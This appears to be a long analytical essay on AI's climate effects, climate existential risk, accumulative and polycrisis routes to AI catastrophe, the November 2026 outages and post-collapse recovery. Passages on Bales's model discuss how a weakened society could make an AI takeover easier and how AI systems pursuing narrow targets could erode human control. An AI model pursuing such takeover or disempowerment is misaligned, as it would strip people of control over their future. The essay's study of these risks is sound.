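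Early warnings about AI and the climate focused on training single models. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that one elaborate search for a better language model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. Google researchers later calculated that the search had emitted 88 times less than that, and that training GPT-3, a much larger model, had emitted 552 tonnes. Data centres emitted more than 300,000 times as much as GPT-3's training in 2024. Estimates for training single models are now a poor guide to AI's total emissions, which depend on how many people use it and for what. The energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but AI agents and video generators can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text reply.

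The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. If data centres emitted 350 million tonnes a year for fifty years, the total of 17.5 billion tonnes would warm the world by about 0.008°C. That is worth avoiding, but it's far too little to turn a manageable climate into a catastrophic one.

AI's help to the oil and gas industry is much harder to assess. Companies use it to interpret rock surveys, choose where to drill and keep wells running, which can make it profitable to extract more. In 2019 ExxonMobil said that Microsoft's cloud and data tools could help it produce up to 50,000 more barrels a day in the Permian Basin, an American oilfield, by 2025. Burning that much oil would release about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 4 per cent of what data centres emit. Some of that oil would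 replace oil from elsewhere, but this was one company in one region, and a worldwide total could be many times larger. The IEA discusses AI in oil and gas production only as a way to find methane leaks, so its comparison of AI's harms and benefits leaves out any extra fuel that AI helps extract.

### What AI may save

The same analysis estimates that existing uses of AI could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, four times what it then expected data centres to emit. Software can tune a building's heating to save around 10 per cent of its energy, or improve the fuel mix in a cement works. The total saving would be about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated": IEA report* (2025), much less than the world needs. It depends on widespread adoption, for which the IEA saw "currently no momentum", and could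 be marginal without it.

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, are more optimistic. They estimate that by 2035 AI could cut emissions in three sectors by the equivalent of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while data centres would emit 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Better forecasting and management of electricity grids would save 1.8 billion tonnes by letting them use more wind and solar power. Shared transport would save 0.4 billion, and cheaper battery materials and better-placed chargers for electric cars another 0.2 billion.

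The rest of the saving, between 0.9 and 3.0 billion tonnes, comes from people eating less meat and dairy. This change in diet has barely started, yet it accounts for more than half of the highest estimate. Stern and colleagues assume that AI will help companies find plant-based and other proteins with better taste and texture. In their most ambitious scenario, these products take 27 to 50 per cent of the market, compared with 8 to 14 per cent without AI.

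Neither estimate subtracts rebound effects, where a saving leads people to use more of something. For instance, if driverless taxis are cheap and comfortable, people may take them instead of buses and trains. Stern and colleagues also leave out AI's effects on high-emission industries, such as oil.

Economic growth could also cancel the savings. The IEA now estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3 per cent of what the world's consumers use. It also estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent that year. If both happened in full, energy use could end up slightly lower or higher. The effect on emissions would depend on how clean the energy was, which governments influence much more than AI does.

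*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI and the environment and classed 82 per cent as positive about AI's effects. But researchers often study applications because they are meant to help the environment. Only 11 per cent of the studies looked at wider changes such as rebound effects, and just 53 per cent of those were positive.

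Nobody knows whether AI will raise or lower emissions overall. If companies and households widely adopt the useful applications, the emissions savings could easily exceed what data centres emit. Extra oil production and faster economic growth could cancel those savings, and AI's effect on elections and laws could outweigh all of these effects, in either direction. Anyone who claims that AI is blocking climate action has to estimate its political effect, because data centres' electricity use alone can't support the claim.

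### How much existential risk climate change carries

In 2020, Ord estimated the direct existential risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 and gave climate change a larger role as a risk factor. In 2024, he judged that the existential risk had fallen, partly because many of the direst predictions assumed the highest of four standard paths for future emissions. The world is now clearly well below that path, somewhere between the two lowest.

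Scientists have also become more certain about climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that would eventually follow if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. When Ord wrote his book, the IPCC's likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher figure. The range is now 2.5 to 4°C, and the IPCC is 95 per cent sure that sensitivity is below 5°C. Much of the existential risk came from the possibility that the climate was far more sensitive than expected.

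Ord points out that human action lowered emissions, whereas the climate was never as sensitive as people had feared. Bad politics could therefore reverse some of the progress on emissions, but it couldn't make the climate more sensitive. So far it hasn't reversed much of that progress. Evans reports that emissions may have peaked in 2025, though the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century.

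One reply is that a given level of warming now looks more harmful. In its 2023 synthesis report, the IPCC judged that several kinds of risk become high at lower temperatures than it had thought in 2014, in some cases by about a degree. Two degrees of warming might therefore be about as worrying today as three seemed then. This is a fair correction to a purely optimistic reading, but the IPCC was assessing damage such as dying coral reefs and extreme weather, and assumed little or no adaptation. We can't infer from its judgements how likely civilisation is to collapse.

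Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists have neglected this question, and called for research on warming of 3°C and above and on how famine, extreme weather, war and disease might combine. Around 30 million people now live where the average annual temperature is above 29°C. With high emissions and rapid population growth, that could rise to 2 billion by 2070, including many people in India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. *Climate Endgame* also discusses possible surprises in the climate. For example, very high concentrations of carbon dioxide might break up some low clouds that reflect sunlight, adding about 8°C of warming.

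*Climate Endgame* gives no probability of extinction or collapse, but its case for research doesn't depend on one, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that climate research already relies too heavily on implausibly high emissions, and that overstating the danger also does harm. Their complaint about emissions and the paper's complaint that catastrophic outcomes are understudied may both be right, since a study can assume extreme emissions and still cover only, say, wheat yields, leaving out how hungry people and frightened governments would respond.

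John Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022) gives very low estimates of the risk. He could not construct a model in which the direct risk of extinction exceeded 1 in 100,000. His best guess for the indirect risk, through war and other dangers, was also about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. One of his arguments is that mammals flourished about 50 million years ago, when the Earth was more than 10°C warmer than before industrialisation. Farming in such a climate would become much harder in the tropics but remain possible elsewhere, and people have time to adapt.

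The ancient comparison is good evidence that heat alone would not make the planet uninhabitable. It is less helpful about civilisation, because nobody then depended on harvests or lived in states with nuclear weapons, and species had much longer to adjust. An argument of this kind can also support only so much confidence. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Halstead has missed something important, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 10, that possibility alone adds 1 in 10,000, ten times his best guess. The direct risk still seems very low. The indirect risk is much more uncertain, and it accounts for most of the disagreement about climate change as an existential danger.

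### What a delay would add

Suppose that AI-driven deadlock delays global emissions cuts by five years. This assumption favours a large AI effect, since it covers every country and attributes the entire delay to AI. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, including from clearing forests. If emissions stay level for five years and then follow the path they would otherwise have taken, five years late, the delay adds 200 billion tonnes. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the extra warming is 0.09°C, with a likely range of 0.05 to 0.13°C.

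The added existential risk is then

extra warming × risk added by each degree

Nobody has measured the last number, the existential risk from one degree of warming, so the table uses three values. The lowest, 1 in 100,000, equals Halstead's best guess for the total indirect risk from climate change. The middle value, 1 in 1,000, equals Ord's 2020 figure for the total direct risk. The highest, 1 in 100, is the top of the range Ord gave for climate change as a risk factor. These figures are all totals, so using them for a single degree is a rough assumption.

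| Worldwide delay | Extra warming | Each degree adds 1 in 100,000 | Each degree adds 1 in 1,000 | Each degree adds 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.018°C | 1 in 5.6 million | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 5 years | 0.09°C | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10 years | 0.18°C | 1 in 560,000 | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 560 |

The answer depends most on the choice of the last number, which changes it a thousandfold. Lengthening the delay from one year to ten changes it tenfold, and uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds changes it by a factor of little more than two.

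A delay in one country would cause less warming. If the gap between Rhodium's two projections for the United States lasted ten years, it would add 8 to 14 billion tonnes of emissions and about 0.005°C of warming.

The calculation treats every degree of warming as equally dangerous, which is almost certainly wrong. Warming from 4 to 5°C is probably worse than warming from 1 to 2°C, and a little extra warming could matter much more if it pushed an ice sheet or a rainforest past a threshold. Those effects would justify a higher figure for the last number. But for a five-year delay to add even 1 in 1,000 to existential risk, each degree would have to add about 1.1 percentage points, slightly more than the top of Ord's range for climate change's entire contribution as a risk factor.

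## How several harms could combine into a catastrophe

The estimates so far cover one harm at a time, and most of them are small. Estimating harms separately could miss the danger of several happening together. For example, a country might be able to cope with a long blackout or a banking collapse, but not with both in the same year. Someone who studied the two dangers separately would conclude that the country was safe.

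### Sudden and gradual routes

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large event causes it, such as a paperclip-maximising AI seizing the world's resources. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

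In the decisive case, the catastrophe starts with one superintelligent system. It has access to nearly everything, including factories, markets and power grids, so its influence spreads everywhere at once. Each computer it acquires also makes it better at acquiring more, and nothing counteracts this growth.

In the accumulative case, harm starts with many ordinary AI systems, such as trading programs, chatbots and surveillance cameras. Each mainly affects its own part of society, but the effects spread to other parts and can reinforce themselves. For example, a government may increase surveillance, citizens may resist, and the government may respond with still more surveillance. Kasirzadeh expects partial recoveries along the way, but society gradually loses its ability to correct itself, and eventually a modest shock is enough to set off failures that make one another worse.

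She compares this to climate change, where each tonne of carbon dioxide does almost no harm by itself. The comparison explains how small causes can add up. But physicists can measure carbon dioxide and calculate roughly how much warming it causes, while nobody has a similar measure for the strength of a society.

### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

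By 2040, in her story, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household appliances and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs. Democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves. Nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

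In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power to billions of people on three continents at once. Financial markets crash and riots break out. After years of disinformation, people distrust officials and one another, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications networks also start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

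Most of these steps have some precedent, though usually a smaller or shorter one.

| Step | Closest precedent | Difference from the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Society weakens beforehand | Americans' trust in their government has fallen for decades | The decline began long before modern AI |
| Cyberattack on power grids | Hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015 | Power returned within about six hours |
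| Vast blackout | About 600 million people in India lived in the areas affected in 2012 | Most had power again within a day |
| Market crash | The financial crisis of 2008 spread around the world | Governments rescued the banks |
| Unrest | Looting and arson broke out during New York's 1977 blackout | The much larger North American blackout of 2003 was mostly peaceful |
| Failed coordination | Many governments restricted exports of medical supplies in 2020 | Scientists still shared data and developed vaccines quickly |
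| Wider war | The Depression of the 1930s helped bring Hitler to power | The war began a decade after the crash |
| Permanent worldwide collapse | None | |

The whole chain has no precedent. In several of these cases, people stopped the damage before it reached the next step, which is a reason to doubt that one step easily leads to another.

The risk of permanent collapse depends heavily on how likely each step is to lead to the next, as a rough calculation shows. After the cyberattack and blackout, five more things have to happen: a crash, unrest, failed coordination, a wider war and permanent collapse. If each has a 20 per cent chance of following from the one before, the attack has a 1 in 3,125 chance of ending in permanent collapse. If each has a 50 per cent chance, that rises to 1 in 32, nearly a hundred times higher. These numbers are invented, but the calculation supports Kasirzadeh's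 emphasis on what happens before the attack, because a society that has become somewhat worse at handling every step is in far more danger than one with a single weak point. The calculation also covers only one path to collapse, and there could be many others.

### Why two shocks can be worse than their sum

Suppose a society can survive either a long blackout or a banking collapse, but not both in the same decade. Each has a 10 per cent chance of happening in any decade. The chance of both is

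P(both) = P(blackout) × P(banking collapse if there is a blackout)

If a blackout and a banking collapse each have a 10 per cent chance of happening and are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If a blackout raises the chance of a banking collapse to 50 per cent, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. This can be true even if banking collapses are no more common overall, because more of them coincide with blackouts. Shocks can be correlated because one causes the other, or because they have a common cause, such as a fault in software that both power companies and banks use.

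According to *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Ord argued in his 2020 book that a single risk is more likely to strike than two or more in unison. That holds in this example, since one particular shock is always at least as likely as that shock and another together. But a single shock here does no permanent damage, so all the existential risk comes from the less likely case in which shocks strike together.

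When there are more kinds of shock, the answer also depends on how many it takes to make society collapse. Suppose there are six, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening in a decade. In the middle column of the table, they are independent. In the last column, half the decades are tense and half are calm. Each shock has a 20 per cent chance in a tense decade and no chance in a calm one, so its average chance is still 10 per cent.

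| Shocks needed for collapse | Chance per decade if independent | Chance per decade if clustered in tense decades |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 17% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 0.85% |

Clustering raises the risk of catastrophe by about half if two shocks are enough to cause it, and more than sixfold if it takes four. But the number of shocks needed matters even more. If the shocks are independent, catastrophe is about ninety times less likely when it takes four than when it takes two.

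AI could also make a society less safe just by slowing its recovery from shocks. For example, a society might face two independent shocks that each strike about once every twenty years, and collapse only if one arrives before it has recovered from the other. That would happen about once in 200 years if recovery takes one year, and about once in 67 years if it takes three, even though the shocks are no more frequent or severe. This is perhaps the simplest version of the accumulative hypothesis.

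### Bales's polycrisis model

Bales splits his argument into three claims. The first, HARMS, is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. The second, INTERACTION, is that these harms will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. The third, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined damage will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

He assumes a future that starts out much like the present. Power remains divided among many governments, companies and other human institutions. Change is fast, but people can keep up with it, at least with the help of AI tools. AI agents become common, but none pursues a goal without limit, as the paperclip maximiser does. AI still becomes much more capable and central to the economy, the armed forces and research. The argument therefore does not depend on a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, which some readers may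 find far-fetched.

HARMS is the easiest claim to accept. Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power, and the argument requires only that enough of them happen. Some have precedents, such as the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

For INTERACTION, he could have gone through the harms in pairs, and he gives a few examples, such as hackers stealing the knowledge needed to build AI-designed weapons. He relies mainly on a more general mechanism, in which some harms make society worse at dealing with any problem at all. He describes four ways this could happen:

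- Unemployment and inequality could break the social contract, in the way that Turchin, Acemoglu and Johnson describe, and leave the state weaker.
- Repeated emergencies could use up a society's money, staff and attention. Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks, and a long run of disasters can make people defeatist.
- Rich people could protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities. They would then notice less of the harm and have less reason to stop it, although they hold much of the power to do so.
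- Disinformation could leave people misinformed or distrustful of good sources, so that they cannot agree on what the problem is.

All four could slow a society's recovery, which appears dangerous in the small model, but the evidence for them is uneven. An emergency clearly uses up hospital beds, but experiments on feeds and chatbots found mostly modest effects on opinion, and research on unrest hasn't shown that AI is weakening states. Bales also grants that AI could make governments more capable.

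He then describes three ways a polycrisis could end in an existential catastrophe. His starting assumptions describe the world before the harms have changed it, so they no longer apply here.

One possible catastrophe is an extreme concentration of power, in which a few companies, countries or rulers get most of the benefits of AI and use surveillance and autonomous weapons to protect their position. Disinformation and weak institutions make them harder to stop. If they keep control indefinitely, humanity could lose nearly all of its best possible futures.

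Another possibility is a systemic loss of control, in which companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refuse fall behind. The AI systems then compete on behalf of narrow groups, or pursue measurable targets such as economic output even when this harms human wellbeing. Social media feeds that maximize engagement have the same problem with measurable targets on a much smaller scale. People might see that things were going badly, but any group that stopped using AI would fall behind its rivals.

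Finally, the crisis could make an AI takeover easier. The usual argument that AI could take over requires an AI that is both extremely capable and extremely determined to gain power. Bales argues that much less would be enough in a society already in crisis. If a few powerful organisations controlled most things and had handed much of that control to AI, AI systems would have less left to seize. He mentions a theory that the Spanish conquered parts of South America more easily than North America because power was more concentrated in those parts of South America. A divided and exhausted society would also be slower to notice the danger and agree on what to do.

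This ending matters most for whether AI's harm to society should be grouped with AI takeover. Disinformation and inequality would be early stages of a path that ends in takeover, so someone who cared only about preventing takeover would still have a reason to care about disinformation. To use invented numbers again, suppose a polycrisis has a 20 per cent chance of happening and would raise the chance of a takeover from 10 to 15 per cent. The possibility of a polycrisis would then add one percentage point to existential risk, ten times Ord's 2020 estimate of the direct risk from nuclear war. This supports the risk-factor reading, because the takeover is still what destroys humanity's future.

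A polycrisis might instead make people more wary of AI. Bales doubts that this would leave them better off overall, since the same crisis would make them worse at acting on their fears. A polycrisis could also cut off the money and electricity that AI developers need, as a civil war might, so it could make an AI takeover more or less likely.

Bales argues that such a catastrophe is plausible, without claiming that it is likely. He compares his approach to the way NASA examines how a space mission could fail, without trying to prove that it will. For the same reason, he sets aside most of AI's benefits, such as better defences against hackers, and concentrates on cases where the harm dominates. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but his paper doesn't estimate how likely they are, and any estimate would have to include the benefits he sets aside.

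A permanent dictatorship requires a very capable state, but much of the argument for INTERACTION is about states becoming less capable. Bales replies that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or weaken a state until an authoritarian takes it over and rebuilds it. Both could happen, though the second adds another step to an already long chain of events.

### Losing control without a collapse

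In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could lose its future even if nothing breaks down. They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders.

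If AI could do all this work better or more cheaply, companies and governments would have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. Under what they call relative disempowerment, the milder outcome, people may be richer than today but have little say in what happens. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI-run businesses can outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could become irreversible and might end in extinction.

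Fixing one part of the problem can make another worse. A government could prevent poverty by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups this process with the accumulative kind under gradual loss of control. Both are slow, but the blackouts and riots of the MISTER story would alarm everyone, whereas during gradual disempowerment the economy might grow, crime might fall, and each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked.

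Civil unrest also has nearly opposite roles in the two accounts. Kasirzadeh treats riots as a step towards collapse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues treat the possibility of revolt as one of the last checks on a government, and one that AI-assisted policing could remove. Gradual disempowerment is a good reason to think an existential catastrophe could be slow, but it gives little support to the claim that AI will cause one through civil war.

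Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for including only feedback loops that make things worse, as if people would watch a disaster develop without organising against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI during their 2023 strike. Jedlička also suggests that the European Union's stronger protections for workers may help it absorb job losses, and that China's government can control how AI spreads. It therefore seems more likely that countries will follow different paths, some of which reverse, than that the whole world will decline together.

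This is a strong objection to the idea that AI will displace people smoothly and gradually, but it doesn't imply a more peaceful future. Jedlička thinks serious social conflict is more likely than either account implies, perhaps between people who make their living from AI and people who have lost their jobs to it. Resistance could stop the gradual displacement and still lead to the violence that worries those who call AI-driven civil war an existential risk.

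### Testing the accumulative hypothesis

To the objection that her model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful, Kasirzadeh replies that its complexity is an advantage. The real world is complex, she argues, and the paperclip story leaves most of that complexity out. She wants researchers to monitor how AI's effects combine, look for early signs of instability and test the hypothesis with computer simulations.

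A realistic model may need many parts, but the hypothesis also needs a threshold for how much disruption is dangerous. In the six-shock example, moving the threshold from two shocks to four changed the risk about ninetyfold. Kasirzadeh leaves the threshold for later work, suggesting that researchers could set it using historical trends, risk assessments, expert opinion and regular monitoring. Until they do, the hypothesis is compatible with both decades of calm and decades of turmoil, because society could always be just short of the threshold.

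She sees no reason to think a gradual catastrophe is initially less plausible than a sudden one. She may be right, but that doesn't show that the two are equally likely. The hypothesis that would settle the question also hasn't been tested, so neither view should be accepted by default.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh suggests financial crises as a model for accumulative risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. When one ran short, it could borrow from the others, so its difficulties did not lead to stricter rules. Although no bank had set out to cause a crisis, reserves eventually fell so low that the whole system was vulnerable to a shock it would once have survived.

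Finance also provides an example of how to measure this kind of weakness. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a sudden shock. Vredenburgh would like ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI. That would be much harder. Regulators can count a bank's reserves, but there is no agreed figure for how much public trust a country needs to get through a blackout.

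Bales notes that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation of AI, which would reduce other harms. In that case, two harms would do less damage together than separately. Aviation became much safer partly because investigators learned from crashes. But a plane crash is obvious, while a slow loss of reserves, as in Vredenburgh's example, may cause no accident until it is too late. She adds that a cautious regulator may not stop the loss either, because each new use of AI adds so little risk that it seems acceptable on its own, even if the total isn't.

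Harms can also build up without ever becoming existential. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative" for harm from repeated, everyday use of AI. It treats such risks as separate from existential ones, but argues that they deserve sustained attention "just as existential AI risks do". Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the build-up leads to a catastrophe that is not existential. That version is much easier to defend because it doesn't require the damage to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing AI could cause severe disruption is not enough to show that it could bring about a permanent end.

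### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026 several important computer systems failed within a week. Microsoft's email and office services went down around the world on 11 November. Two days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted most flights in the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing payments on 16 November, and the next day Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) reported failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

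The FAA's failure was a small example of faults combining. According to the Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), technicians in Arkansas tried and failed to install a new router in October. On 13 November a technician forced the installation through, although a flaw in a fibre-optic line was preventing the router from working properly. A flood of messages then overwhelmed the network, and radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The backup lines were little help because the same fault affected them too. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, and said it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control.

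We have less reason to think that the week's outages were connected. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, quotes a magazine writer who said the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence". Independent events sometimes cluster, just as a fair coin sometimes lands heads five times in a row. Mathis also cites a newspaper report that experts blamed most of the failures on attempts to fix security flaws that AI had found. But that doesn't fit the FAA's explanation, and Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI.

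AI could realistically make different organisations' systems more likely to fail at the same time, even when nobody is attacking them. If AI finds a serious flaw in software that thousands of organisations use, they all have to change their systems at about the same time, and some of them will make mistakes. The NSA's outage fits this pattern. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not come back up as expected after the agency patched flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. AI had helped to find those flaws.

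The outages led to conspiracy theories and panic buying, which is how the MISTER story might begin. But most of the affected services soon came back, and the later steps did not follow. A week like this can show that modern systems are fragile in places, but not whether society as a whole is getting closer to collapse, because nobody has measured how much more disruption society could have taken.

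In response to the accident, L3Harris asked the router's manufacturer to change its software. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, asked Congress for $50 billion for the FAA, almost twice his earlier request, but some influential lawmakers warned that he might not get it all. More generally, software repairs may not keep up with attacks. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them.

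## Whether a collapsed society would recover

Most of the services that failed in November 2026 were working again within days. After a collapse like the one in the MISTER story, repairs might take centuries or never happen. If people eventually rebuilt, the collapse would not count as an existential catastrophe, however many people it had killed.

A collapsed society could have a very long time to recover. In the *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill cautiously assumes that Earth will stay habitable for people for perhaps 500 million years. A dark age of 10,000 years, about twice as long as people have had writing, would take up 0.002 per cent of that.

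Some philosophers think a disaster that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills nearly everyone. Derek Parfit argued that losing all future generations would be a far greater tragedy than the deaths of even 99 per cent of people alive, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. But people who make this comparison usually assume that the remaining 1 per cent would rebuild, as the forum post *Irrecoverable collapse* points out.

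### Whether a collapse that spreads would also last

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations have collapsed without humanity going extinct or becoming unable to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, so a failure in one region or industry could quickly affect everyone. Her example is covid, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and everyday life around the world.

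Covid is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but not that it would last, since the world economy was larger in 2021 than before the pandemic.

A collapse that spread further might also last longer, because fewer neighbours would be left to help, and after a worldwide collapse there might be none. Rome had about 30 per cent of the world's population at its height, according to a source list by the video maker Kurzgesagt, so most people lived outside the empire. When the western half fell, the eastern half survived for another thousand years. The closest ancient parallel to Kasirzadeh's connected world is the network of Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean, which began to collapse in about 1200 BCE. Greece lost writing for about four centuries. When Greeks began to write again, they adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, who had suffered less during the period.

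A collapse would cut many of the links that had helped it spread. Survivors would live in scattered groups with little trade or travel between them, so a drought or an epidemic that destroyed one group would often miss the others. Interconnection is therefore a reason to expect a wider collapse and perhaps a slower recovery, but it doesn't show that recovery would fail.

### The case for recovery

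In research for the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez asked how likely societal collapse would be to cause human extinction within about a generation. She defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as power, industrial farming and effective government, for more than six months.

| Deaths in the initial disaster | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
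|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

In the first case, half the population dies. Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would then collapse everywhere, though some experts disagree. If it did, she expects people to live on stored food and other supplies for between a year and a decade, and to fight over some of them. After that, she expects only several tens of millions to survive, by hunting, gathering and simple farming. But between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and many already have the skills they would need.

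People without those skills can die even where others thrive. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, although the Inuit had hunted there for thousands of years. For everyone to die, however, every group of survivors would have to fail, and Rodriguez thinks that between 100 and 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the Earth. She calculates the chance of extinction if 8 million people survive in n separate groups, each with a chance q of dying out:

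chance of extinction = qⁿ

If the survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000 and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 100,000 and each group faces the same risk, the chance of extinction is 45 per cent, although a group that large would be much less likely to die out.

The formula assumes that the groups' fates are independent. A 1 per cent chance of something that would kill all 800 groups, such as an engineered disease that persisted in animals, would raise the risk of extinction to at least 1 per cent, about thirty times higher than the formula gives. Rodriguez also worries that survivors might avoid one another for fear of infection, leaving each group too small to last. She guesses that extinction would be more likely than survival only if the initial disaster left somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people.

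People could survive a collapse without ever recovering, remaining at subsistence level permanently, as in Greaves's example of a nuclear war. Rodriguez left out both this possibility and a lasting dystopia in her first study.

A small population alone would probably not prevent a recovery. If 800,000 survivors increased by 1 per cent a year, the population would return to 8 billion after about 900 years. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would take about 9,000 years. Survivors would also have advantages that the first farmers lacked, including crops bred over thousands of years, books, and huge amounts of already refined metal.

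Survivors who lost farming would probably reinvent it, since people invented it independently in several parts of the world. It is less certain that they would industrialise again. Industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and other countries learned from it. It may have been bound to happen somewhere or may have required unusual luck.

Past disasters were also too small or too local to settle the question. By one popular estimate in MacAskill's notes, Genghis Khan's conquests killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, yet civilisation continued. European diseases may have killed as much as 90 per cent of the people in the Americas, according to Wiblin and colleagues. But colonisers then took over much of the land, so nobody can tell how well the survivors would have rebuilt on their own.

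Some local collapses were permanent. *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025), a history of societal collapse, describes Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people beside the Mississippi about a thousand years ago. Its population halved within fifty years, and a little over a century later everyone had left the city and a large area around it. Nobody rebuilt Cahokia, but a much larger city, St Louis, now stands across the river. A society can therefore disappear permanently without ending civilisation in its region, although the people who built St Louis brought their technology from elsewhere.

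MacAskill thinks humanity would probably recover even from a disaster that killed 99 per cent of people. Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on the question, agrees that extinction after a collapse and an unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely. He summarised the chapter in a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video based on MacAskill's book. The evidence on survival supports these judgements fairly well, though no such collapse has ever happened and the evidence on reindustrialisation is thinner.

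### The case against recovery

Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools. People have since used up much of the coal and oil that is easiest to extract, and survivors of a collapse might need modern machines to get at the rest. MacAskill considers this a reason to stop burning fossil fuels now, so that some remain for anyone who has to rebuild.

A coal shortage might slow a recovery without preventing it. Britain mined less than 20 million tonnes of coal in 1800, when its industrial revolution was well under way, whereas the world now mines about 9 billion tonnes a year. One large open-cast mine could therefore supply a society like early industrial Britain for decades, if survivors lived near enough to use it. They could also make iron with charcoal, as some Brazilian companies do today, and get electricity from rivers.

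Severe warming would last much longer than a nuclear winter, which Rodriguez expects to be over within about a decade. In a second study, Rodriguez notes that temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to current levels. If a hotter climate made farming and later technology much harder, humanity might stagnate for millennia. In the worst case, a society would burn all the fossil fuels it could reach before it collapsed. According to models that Wiblin and colleagues cite, this would warm the world by 9 to 13°C by 2300. It would also leave survivors with little fuel.

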